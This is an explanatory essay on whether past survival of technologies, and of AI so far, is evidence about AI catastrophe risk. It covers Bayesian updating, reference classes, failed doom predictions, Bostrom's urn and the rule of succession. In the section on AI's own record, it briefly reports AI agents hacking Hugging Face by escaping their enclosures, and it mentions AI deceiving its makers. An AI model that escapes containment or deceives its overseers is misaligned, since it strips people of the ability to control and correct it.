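# Whether past technological survival is evidence about AI catastrophe risk

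## What a record of survival can show

Humans have invented many technologies, and none has caused human extinction. People have also used artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Some people take these facts as reasons to expect that humanity will survive future AI as well. Others attribute them to luck, or think that the past cases are too unlike future AI to be much evidence about its risks.

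A survival record is the observation that a feared outcome has not happened over some number of technologies or years. The technology record is that no invention so far has caused human extinction. The AI record is that no AI system so far has caused an AI catastrophe, a broader category than extinction that includes any event in which AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control over the future.

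The inference from the technology record runs like this:

1. People have invented many technologies, including several that their contemporaries expected to destroy civilization.
2. None of these technologies has caused human extinction.
3. AI is another technology.
4. So AI will probably not cause human extinction.

A commenter on the writer Richard Hanania's website wrote that there have been a lot of technologies and "none have ever killed us all". Ben Landau-Taylor makes a longer version of this argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which reviews a century of popular predictions of catastrophe (aerial bombing, nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution, global warming) and observes that civilization has survived.

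The inference from the AI record has the same shape:

1. People have used AI systems for decades, and lately on a very large scale.
2. None of these systems has caused a catastrophe.
3. Future AI systems will resemble them in whatever matters for safety.
4. So future AI systems will probably not cause a catastrophe.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post on how to answer people who dismiss AI risk, reconstructs an argument much like the first, that claims of extinction risk are generally dubious because predictions of human extinction have never come true. The post, which holds that the risk is real, calls this argument technically valid but weak. The argument isn't strictly valid, since its premises could all be true and its conclusion false, but the same is true of every argument from past cases to a new one, including the good ones. Such arguments should be judged by how much their premises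 support the conclusion, and probability theory has a standard way of measuring that.

### How a non-event can be evidence

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the popular slogan to the contrary. If a large drug trial finds no harmful effects, that is some evidence that the drug is safe, because a harmful drug would probably have harmed somebody in the trial. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, states the underlying principle that evidence shifts probability toward hypotheses in proportion to how likely they made that evidence.

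The measure of that shift is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it in terms of odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

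Suppose somebody starts out 20% confident that a new technology is dangerous and 80% confident that it is safe. Humanity was certain to survive until now if the technology is safe, and had a 90% chance of surviving if it is dangerous. The fact that humanity has survived multiplies the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio, which is 90% divided by 100%, or 0.9. The odds fall from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 0.225, which is a probability of about 18%.

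The same calculation is easier to follow with a hundred imaginary worlds. The technology is dangerous in twenty of them, and eighteen of those survive, as do all eighty safe worlds. An observer in one of the ninety-eight surviving worlds has an 18 in 98 chance of living with a dangerous technology.

So survival has moved the estimate by less than two percentage points, because it was nearly as probable on the dangerous hypothesis as on the safe one. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, was 0.9, and a ratio of exactly 1 would have changed nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a much larger ratio. A randomly chosen American who was alive at the start of 2000 had a little under a 1% chance of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older should raise the estimate to about 8%, because the likelihood ratio is about ten.

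Survival would be stronger evidence against the dangerous hypothesis if the hypothesized danger had been greater. If the hypothesis had left only a 10% chance of survival, surviving would have cut its probability from 20% to about 2%. Survival also refutes any hypothesis that made catastrophe by now certain. Seventy years after the mathematician John von Neumann warned about where technology was heading, Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* makes the modest claim that advanced technology does not inevitably bring catastrophe. Refuting those hypotheses is about all the support that claim needs.

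Repeated survival also makes the update larger. The table uses the same 20% starting point and 90% chance of survival, but the 90% now applies to each of several independent trials.

| Trials survived | Chance of surviving them all, if dangerous | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 18% |
| 10 | 35% | 8% |
| 30 | 4% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

One survival is compatible with nearly any opinion about how large a risk is, but fifty would convince most people that it is low, provided they were all trials of the same danger.

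The starting estimate also matters. Someone who began at 80% instead of 20% would end, after one survival, at about 78%. Two people can therefore agree on the likelihood ratio and stay almost as far apart as before. Statisticians face this problem whenever they estimate the rate of something that has never happened. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that choosing neutral starting assumptions does not solve this problem, because different assumptions that seem neutral can give conflicting advice. They recommend openly including whatever else one knows in the starting estimate. For AI, that means arguments about how the systems work and what they could do, which no count of past survivals can replace.

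As long as danger makes survival less likely, survival alone can lower an estimate of danger or leave it unchanged, but it cannot raise it. Someone who thinks history should make people more worried has to point to something besides survival, such as how narrow some of the escapes were.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

The two records cover different events, so a conclusion drawn from one does not always apply to the other. World War II killed around seven percent of Europe's population, according to Landau-Taylor in Palladium, but it did not break the record of human survival, and it would not have done so even if it had killed seventy percent. An argument from that record that AI will not kill everyone therefore doesn't show whether it might kill a third of humanity. But a good argument that AI catastrophes of every size are improbable is also an argument that extinction is improbable,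 because extinction is the extreme case of catastrophe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a set of possible endpoints. It separately considers how a local failure grows into a global catastrophe and how a catastrophe becomes existential. A technology could be dangerous at one of these steps but not the other. The endpoints also differ in the record they leave. Extinction would leave nobody to record it, whereas survivors can count the dead of a war or famine. After a permanent loss of human control, people could still be alive but disagree about whether it had happened.

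### Four conditions for strong evidence

Neither side needs to reject any of this arithmetic. The dispute is about whether the two records meet the conditions under which survival is strong evidence about the next case. There are four:

1. The record contains many real trials.
2. Those trials resemble the next case.
3. The hazard has stayed stable.
4. The record would have looked different had the danger been high.

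How much people can learn about past danger from a record of survival depends on whether catastrophe had a real chance to happen and whether the record could have looked different. The lesson applies to AI only to the extent that AI resembles the earlier technologies and the conditions that affected survival remain stable.

Medicine has a rule of thumb for judging risk when nothing has gone wrong yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns surgeons against calling a technique safe on that basis, and recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of *n* patients has suffered some complication, one can be 95% confident that the chance of it is at most about 3/*n*. This is because, if each operation has a chance *p* of the complication, the probability of *n* operations in a row without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly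 3/*n*. Thirty operations without the complication therefore cannot rule out a rate of 10%, and three hundred cannot rule out 1%. By the same rule, seventy years without a catastrophe cannot rule out an annual chance of about 4%, which few people would consider safe.

Only inventions that could have caused human extinction count toward *n*. A bicycle could not have done so, which means our surviving it was certain in advance and carries no information about how often dangerous inventions kill everyone. The same goes for a chatbot too weak to do large-scale harm, however many conversations it has held. If only five of the thousands of inventions in the technology record could have caused extinction, the 95% bound would be about 45% per invention (the 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for numbers that small). Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many such inventions there have been.

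A survival record also depends on which past cases are counted. A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency one uses to estimate the chance in a new case, and every new case belongs to many. AI is an invention, but it is also a piece of software, a possible weapon and perhaps a new kind of intelligent agent, and these classes have very different histories. Predictions have reference classes too. In a passage he contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo sets aside religious prophecies of doom and keeps only warnings that many relevant experts supported, which leaves Malthusian famine, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. He judges the famine warning false and the other three broadly true, with disaster averted or partly averted because people acted. Petillo says that he listed these from memory and that his readings are partly subjective, so the tally is weak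 evidence by itself. It does show that the choice of reference class can greatly change the conclusion one draws from history, so a reader should want to know why a particular class was chosen.

Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per technology or per year, given that it has not happened yet. The 3/*n* rule assumes a constant hazard. According to the textbook summary in O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the events must be independent and have a constant probability. If the hazard is constant, a long record of survival can be overwhelming evidence that it is low. Thomas discusses a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who assume a constant yearly rate µ, so that the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−µ*t*). Humans have lasted about 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long is less than one in a million at a rate of 7 in 100,000 per year, and over 99%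 at a rate of one in 100 million per year. The evidence therefore favours the low rate by a factor of about a million, compared with barely more than one in the worked example above.

Past survival is better evidence about natural hazards than about technological ones. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reasons that a natural extinction in the next century is unlikely because a hundred centuries have passed without one and nature has not changed much in that time. That second premise does not hold for technology. Although Landau-Taylor scorns prophecies of doom, he grants in Palladium that technology's destructive power grows over time and that civilization is surely closer to being able to destroy itself than it was in 1918. *Memetic Judo #1* extrapolates from the same trend, using an argument borrowed from Connor Leahy. The "blast radius" of the most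 powerful available technology has kept growing, from the club to the nuclear arsenal, so on this argument we should expect it to cover the whole Earth eventually.

But a hazard can also fall. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down people's opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records two speakers who argue that surviving existential threats makes a civilization more resilient. If they are right, each escape lowers the danger of the next encounter, and an estimate that assumes a constant hazard would overstate the danger. Power and resilience could both be growing, and the number of survivals alone does not show which has the larger effect. It also would not warn of a hazard that stays low for years and then jumps, like that of a turkey fed every morning until the farmer kills it for a holiday.

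Last, it must have been possible for the record to turn out badly and for someone to see that it had. Observation selection occurs when some outcomes leave nobody to observe them, so that observers see only the others. A second reader on Hanania's site raised it against the first: if people had invented something able to wipe everyone out, nobody would be around to discuss it. Thomas explains the worry with two everyday cases. A woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only fish longer than six inches, so she can learn little from her catch about how many small fish live in the pond. A man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none of them has died of a heart attack, which is no evidence for the diet. But Thomas adds that if the man had picked his ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached a hundred, that would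 be good evidence for the diet, even though the ten people at the end would look the same. The method that produced the sample therefore matters. Philosophers dispute whether human survival is more like the group picked in old age or the group picked in youth, in a debate over what is called the anthropic shadow.

Selection can also bias the record when no extinction is involved. A list of inventions whose critics turned out to be wrong, such as trains and the printing press, leaves out the inventions whose critics were right. Estimating how often alarms are false requires counting both kinds.

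The AI record presents a more ordinary difficulty, since plenty of people would survive most failures and could report them. Its value as evidence depends on whether dangerous AI would have given earlier signs. Sceptics writing in the magazine Noema hold that any path to extinction by rogue AI would pass a number of checkpoints, which would serve as red flags. On that view, a long period in which AI reached none of them would be evidence of safety, because a dangerous path would probably have reached at least one. If AI could instead become dangerous without visible warning, such a period would be about equally probable whether or not AI was on a dangerous path, and the likelihood ratio would return to roughly 1.

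## The case that past survival makes AI catastrophe unlikely

Several well-known people who do not expect AI to kill everyone give history as one of their reasons. They include the investor Marc Andreessen, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, and the writer Richard Hanania. They and their allies appeal to three different facts, often in the same breath:

- No technology has ever killed everyone.
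- People have often predicted that technology would destroy the world, and they have always been wrong.
- People already use AI widely, and it has not caused a catastrophe.

People who argue from past survival rarely rely on history alone. In a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he is right, AI would not turn on us, regardless of what happened with earlier technologies. He uses history mainly to explain why so many people fear AI.

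### A rule that has always been right

The commenter on Hanania's site who wrote that no technology has ever killed us all also asked how to choose between two arguments that seem equally plausible. If one would have given the right answer at every point in human history and the other the wrong one, which should you trust?

The rule "this invention will not kill everyone" has been right every time so far. Someone could have applied it correctly to gunpowder, steam engines and aircraft without understanding any of them. The argument that AI will kill everyone usually depends on a chain of steps: people build AI far more capable than themselves, its goals conflict with theirs, it acquires the means to act on those goals, and nobody manages to stop it. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is only about 41% likely. Nobody has any experience of the later steps,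 so the 80% estimate for them can't be checked against past cases.

Such chains are also easy to make. *my thoughts on ai safety*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, points out that one can tell a story of unforeseen catastrophe about genetic engineering, social media or video games, which might entrance people so thoroughly that they stop having children. It adds that even universal literacy may have set humanity on a path to dwindling away. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng writes that he sought out people who worry about extinction and asked them how it would happen. Their answers were vague and came down to "it could happen". He says he cannot prove that it won't, but he also cannot prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to wipe us out.

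The odds rule shows how strong an argument for AI catastrophe must be to outweigh the record of past survival. Suppose someone concludes from history that a new technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and she then hears an argument that AI will do it. To raise her estimate to 50%, the argument needs a likelihood ratio of 99, meaning that arguments this convincing turn up 99 times as often for deadly technologies as for harmless ones. If they turn up only ten times as often, her estimate should rise to about 9%.

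So she should still bet on the rule, and this is a real inductive argument that AI will probably not kill everyone. The argument doesn't show that the risk is small enough to ignore, since few people would accept a 9% chance of extinction. It also assumes the 1% figure, which depends on how many past inventions could have killed everyone.

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania makes a related argument that whoever tells the more elaborate story bears the burden of proof, and that many weak objections to such a story can add up to a strong one. He lists eight reasons why AI might not end humanity and gives each a probability. For example, extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns (25%), making AI behave as intended might turn out to be easy (30%), and research might stall (35%). The pessimists are right only if all eight reasons fail, and he puts the chance of that at 12%,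 using numbers he admits he made up. He then allows a 40% chance that nothing could prevent the disaster and a 40% chance that politics would get in the way of a solution, which leaves a 4% chance of a disaster that people could avert.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the eight reasons are independent, but Hanania concedes that some overlap. Merging the two pairs he says are close, and keeping the higher probability from each, raises the 12% to about 22%. One of his readers also objected that a pessimist could use the same method by listing many separate ways for AI to go wrong.

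Even Hanania's original 12% is not reassuring. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, caused alarm in September 2026 by putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Hanania's figure has no deadline, and he expects further objections to lower it. He still agrees that 4% is high enough for people to work on the problem, but he disagrees with those who think extinction is more likely than not.

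### The record of failed predictions

Andreessen claims that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He cites Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper articles. The site highlights their most breathless passages, according to Daily Maverick, and its clippings about AI go back to the 1950s. Ng endorses the argument in *Existential Risk?*, a 2023 letter to his newsletter's readers, and lists some of his favourite examples from the site, including fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies.

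LeCun made the same case at the Munk Debate on AI in 2023. His opponent Yoshua Bengio, another leading computer scientist, said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said this about computers fifty years earlier, and that people had once thought passengers could not breathe on a fast train.

These examples show that people worry too readily about new things, but they show much less about warnings of extinction, because hardly any of them are such warnings. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* goes through nine panics: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games and the internet. Critics feared that these inventions would harm people's memory, morals or privacy, or that cycling would disfigure their faces, but not that any of them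 would wipe out humanity.

Fears from after the First World War offer a better comparison. Landau-Taylor finds in Palladium that popular fear of technology destroying civilization began quite suddenly after that war and became widespread. Victorian intellectuals had worried about running out of coal, but the public took little notice. In a parliamentary debate in 1932, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air power.

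In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller gives more examples of past predictions of catastrophe. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells announced that the end of everything we call life was close and unavoidable. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for a strategic nuclear war and that he didn't believe anything could prevent it. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* adds two fears that seem more like today's. Newspapers in the 1940s warned that the first electronic computers might wipe out humanity, and in 1986 the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler imagined tiny self-replicating machines consuming the biosphere, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

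None of these disasters has happened, but that is not quite the same as all of the predictions having failed.

| Warning | What people feared | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Air war (1932) | The next war would wipe out European civilization | The war came and civilization survived |
| Cobalt bombs (1950) | Lasting fallout would kill all life on Earth | Nobody built one |
| Overpopulation (1968) | Mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s | Population grew and food became more abundant |
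| Nuclear war (1979) | A strategic nuclear war was unavoidable | No such war so far |
| Nuclear winter (1980s) | Soot from burning cities would block sunlight and starve billions | No large nuclear war, so no direct test |
| Grey goo (1986) | Self-replicating machines would consume the biosphere | Nobody has built them |

Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilization, though Landau-Taylor credits interwar writers with foreseeing the bombing of cities. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who popularized the fear of overpopulation, was wrong too. In both cases the supposed cause occurred without the predicted result. Morgenthau was wrong that war was bound to come soon. But the warnings about cobalt bombs, nuclear winter and grey goo described what would happen if somebody built a certain weapon or machine, or fought a certain kind of war. Nobody has done so, so survival cannot show that the results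 would have been mild.

There can be other reasons to doubt these warnings. Landau-Taylor argues that fallout spreads too unevenly to cover the globe, and that smoke from real fires has not behaved as the nuclear winter models predicted. These are technical objections, and their strength does not depend on past survival.

Mueller complains that today's pessimists have learned to avoid Morgenthau's mistake. If they give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and humanity survives, they can claim to have been 90% right. Andreessen asks what observation would prove the pessimists wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the website of their AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) add that the pessimists have no standard argument for critics to answer.

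Mueller is right that surviving one decade barely tests a 10% forecast, but that doesn't make the forecast a trick. People check the accuracy of weather forecasters' 10% chances of rain by looking at many such forecasts together, and they can check warnings of extinction the same way.

### What a false alarm can show

The track record could bear on AI less directly, by showing that warnings are unreliable. Landau-Taylor thinks the public has an appetite for stories about technological apocalypse that has little to do with how dangerous a technology is. He says people give each apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest.

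If Andreessen is right that every important technology causes a panic, then a panic is equally likely whether the technology is dangerous or safe. The panic about AI therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and is not evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe. Andreessen partly concedes this when he says that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic doesn't mean there is nothing to be concerned about. A history of false alarms can be a reason to ignore the panic, but people then have to judge the danger in some other way.

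It also matters who is raising the alarm. TechCentral.ie predicts that people will laugh at the "Great AI Panic" in thirty years, but concedes that the loudest warnings now come from the people who build AI, which it calls new. The critics of elevators and bicycles were mostly journalists and moralists. Warnings from a technology's own experts are rarer, and their record is mixed. The physicist Leo Szilard, who publicized the idea of the cobalt bomb, was describing a possible use of weapons that existed, whereas Drexler later wished he had never coined the term "grey goo".

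Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, uses the track-record argument against the optimists. He writes that the people who worry about AI have been right about its progress for ten years, while those who called it a bubble or a con have repeatedly been wrong. Most arguments for catastrophe start from a prediction of rapid progress, so this record makes that step more credible, though it does not show that AI will kill people.

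The blogger Scott Alexander has asked how a single false alarm could tell us anything about AI. His example is a social media thread about coffee. Its argument was roughly that people once wrongly thought coffee was dangerous, so people who think AI is dangerous are wrong too. Alexander usually replies that people have also worried about things that did happen. He was puzzled that intelligent people kept finding the argument convincing, and he considered several explanations.

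The coffee example may be meant to show that warnings can be mistaken, which refutes only people who are completely certain of disaster, and few are. Or it may be meant to remind listeners of other false alarms they know about. In that case, Alexander says, the speaker needs to show that false alarms are more common than real dangers that people ignored, and there are plenty of ignored dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol.

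He also considers whether the coffee example might be one small piece of evidence among many, and compares it to the claim that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If someone picked an aspect of the war at random and found Russia ahead, that would be slight evidence for a Russian victory. If they went looking for something Russia was good at, their finding would be almost worthless as evidence, because they were bound to find something.

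Alexander never finds an explanation that satisfies him, and he notices that his own side makes similar arguments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks AI is dangerous, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than a day before Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could do it. That shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which most people already knew. Alexander adds that coffee isn't a good example of a false alarm, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution and the coffee houses sometimes did.

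### Which warnings belong on the list

Alexander's point about tanks also applies to longer lists of examples. On one forum essay's reading, Andreessen and LeCun argue that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, and so are probably overestimating the risks of AI. The essay objects that their examples, such as fire, writing and computers, are all technologies that people kept because they turned out to be safe enough, and whether AI will turn out that way is the question at issue.

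This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. The essay's examples of feared technologies that the filter removed include airships, certain pesticides, and food additives that turned out to cause cancer. Hanania has a similar problem when he says it is hard to think of many technologies that people voluntarily used but that did not make the world better in the long run. His readers quickly thought of asbestos, leaded petrol and cigarettes.

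Pesticides and asbestos refute the claim that feared technologies always turn out to be harmless, but optimists can fairly reply that neither came close to killing everyone. If the question is about extinction, the list of past cases should include every serious warning of extinction, whether or not the technology later did some harm. None of those warnings has come true, so optimists don't need to leave any out to get a perfect record.

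Landau-Taylor's essay provides a rough version of such a list, since it mentions obscure fears as well as famous ones. Excluding AI and the Victorian worry about coal, it includes about a dozen: ever more destructive conventional weapons, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution, global warming, engineered pandemics, electromagnetic pulse weapons, grey goo, particle accelerator accidents and runaway climate feedback. Some of these threatened civilization rather than the whole species, so counting them all favors the optimists.

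If each of the twelve warnings had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance that none would was 28%. If all of them were baseless, it was 100%. The fact that none came true therefore favours the view that such warnings are baseless over the view that one in ten comes true, by about 3.5 to 1, so someone who had taken the warnings about AI on trust should worry less.

The evidence from past survival isn't decisive, however. By the statistical rule that surgeons use for complications they have not yet seen, twelve trials without a catastrophe are compatible with a catastrophe rate as high as 22%. Twelve is also an overcount, because several of the dangers are still with us, and nobody can yet say that the warnings about engineered pandemics or nuclear war were false. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dismisses the fear of AI as one more in a long line of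 imaginary catastrophes, but even it accepts global nuclear war as a real existential risk.

### AI's own record

Some optimists focus on AI itself rather than on past technologies. *Existential Risk?* lists ways AI already helps people, by improving healthcare, making cars safer and making many goods cheaper. Ng acknowledges harms such as bias and lost jobs, but he cannot see how these systems could lead to extinction.

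LeCun has held this position through a year in which AI systems caused some serious trouble. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said they were "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked, and the fault lay with engineers who had built enclosures the agents could escape.

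A sensible engineering argument for this view is that nearly every technology can be built in more wrong ways than right ones, and engineers find the right ones by making mistakes and fixing them. A reader of the forum essay about Andreessen and LeCun pointed out, for example, that vehicle engines used to catch fire much more often. If AI works like this, a long series of limited accidents is part of how it becomes safe, and no single accident should frighten us very much.

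But people don't always prevent the accidents they could. If badly designed enclosures are the problem, the argument for safety depends on companies learning to design better ones before their systems can do much more damage. The reader who defended trial and error acknowledged that it works only if people survive each mistake and find out about it, which is why an AI that deceives its makers would be a special problem.

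### What the argument needs

The three facts support optimism about AI only with some further premises.

1. **For the technology record:** enough past inventions could have killed everyone that their failure to do so is informative, and AI is not much more dangerous than those inventions were.
2. **For the failed predictions:** the list includes the warnings that were right, events have actually tested most of the warnings on it, and the case for worrying about AI is no better than the earlier cases were.
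3. **For the AI record:** future systems will resemble present ones, or will at least go wrong in small and visible ways before they can go wrong in large ones.

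## The case that humanity has been lucky so far

People usually find out how dangerous a technology is only by developing it, so they may have been gambling with every invention and not have lost yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### An urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mix of good and bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, so an ideology or a way of organizing people could also be a black ball.

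People can draw balls from the urn but cannot put them back, because nobody can un-invent anything. Bostrom says our strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ball. He thinks we have avoided one so far because we have "just been lucky", not because our policy has been careful or wise.

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe agree with the optimists that most discoveries and inventions so far have been good for humanity. Bostrom knows of no civilization destroyed by its own inventions, although inventions made elsewhere have destroyed some. A few local populations, such as the Easter Islanders, may have ruined themselves by cutting down their forests.

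### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact in the history of nuclear weapons. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal placed between two sheets of glass.

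Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, and that would spread the secret. He might convince the American government to close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would discover it independently.

In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might respond to the destruction of a few cities by trying to confiscate all glass and batteries, using informers, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. The survivors would still remember how to build one, so the danger would return once people relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

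A small number of people could cause this. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than eight thousand people today, would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom concludes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), adds a calculation that makes this difficulty look less inevitable. Electricity with the same energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. A modern American thermonuclear bomb costs even less, at around $8,000 per kilotonne. The main obstacle to making a bomb is getting the plutonium or uranium, not the energy required, and nobody in 1933 could have known how large that obstacle would be.

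### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more precise version, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That is a world with three features, all of which ours has:

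1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

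Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This is well short of extinction, but 15% is still more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about extinction or permanent ruin.

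Easy nukes are only one way for a world to be vulnerable. Bostrom describes four:

- Mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. This can happen if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, or if extreme harm is moderately easy to cause.
- Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to do something devastating. If missile submarines had been easy to track, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union might each have concluded that it was safer to strike first.
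- Huge numbers of people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total is devastating. Global warming would be like this if the same emissions heated the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.
- A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it with ordinary caution destroy civilization by accident.

A race to build machine superintelligence is Bostrom's example of the second kind that bears most directly on AI. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks.

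Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't imply that civilization is doomed, because a vulnerable world could protect itself by leaving the semi-anarchic condition. He thinks a general solution would take far more effective policing and global governance. At the extreme, he imagines everybody wearing a collar of cameras and microphones, with software monitoring for suspicious behaviour. He leaves open whether such measures would be worth their dangers.

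### What a run of safe draws implies

The urn makes it possible to ask how much reassurance a run of safe draws should give. The usual tool for this is the rule of succession, a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. It follows from a few steps:

1. Let *p* be the fraction of balls that are black. Before any draws, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.
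2. For any particular *p*, the chance of *n* safe draws in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. Averaging this over all the values of *p* gives ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).
4. In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* safe draws in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
5. Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next *m* draws are safe, given that *n* already were. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

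The chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is whatever remains:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For a single draw, *m* is 1 and the chance is 1/(*n* + 2). After ten safe draws, the next ball has a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of being black, and the chance of at least one black ball in the next ten draws is 10 in 21 (about 48%).

A longer safe record lowers the estimated chance that the next draw is a black ball, as the optimists would expect. But the chance of drawing one eventually also depends on how many draws are still to come. If people make as many inventions in the future as they have in the past, the formula gives a chance close to one half that at least one will be a black ball, however long the record is.

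### What counts as a draw

The urn is a metaphor, so anyone who uses the formula has to decide what counts as a draw. A calculation posted on an online forum estimates the chance of a black ball in the next century under each of four definitions.

| One draw is | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
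| A year in the last 250 years | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output, since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

The estimate rises from 1% to 90% without any new information about dangerous technologies.

The calculation's inputs are mostly sound. Its text gives about ten trillion person-years for the next century, but its formula correctly uses one trillion (ten billion people times a hundred years). Using ten trillion would have raised the answer from 62% to 94%. The figure for future output assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year from roughly $120 trillion. Even if the economy stopped growing, the answer in the last row would be about 75%.

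When *n* and *m* are large, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, so the chance of a black ball is approximately *m*/(*n* + *m*), the next century's share of all the draws from the start of the count to the end of that century. This share explains all four answers. For example, the model gives 62% for person-years because the next century will contain about 62% of the person-years between 1750 and the end of that century.

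The size of the unit therefore makes almost no difference. Counting output in millions of dollars instead of billions would multiply *n* and *m* by the same amount and leave the answer at 90%. The answer depends on how much of all inventing lies ahead. The 1% estimate treats a year in the Stone Age as equal to a year with millions of professional scientists, so it is probably the worst of the four on this point. But the 90% estimate assumes that new inventions keep pace with economic output, even though a country can double its output by building more of what it already has.

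### An urn that may hold no black balls

The uniform prior is hard to defend. If *n* is zero, the rule of succession puts the chance of a black ball at one half. By that rule, somebody about to make the first invention in history, perhaps a sharpened stone, should have expected a 50% chance that it would destroy humanity. A uniform prior also gives no weight to the possibility that the urn contains no black balls, so it makes a black ball almost certain if people draw for long enough.

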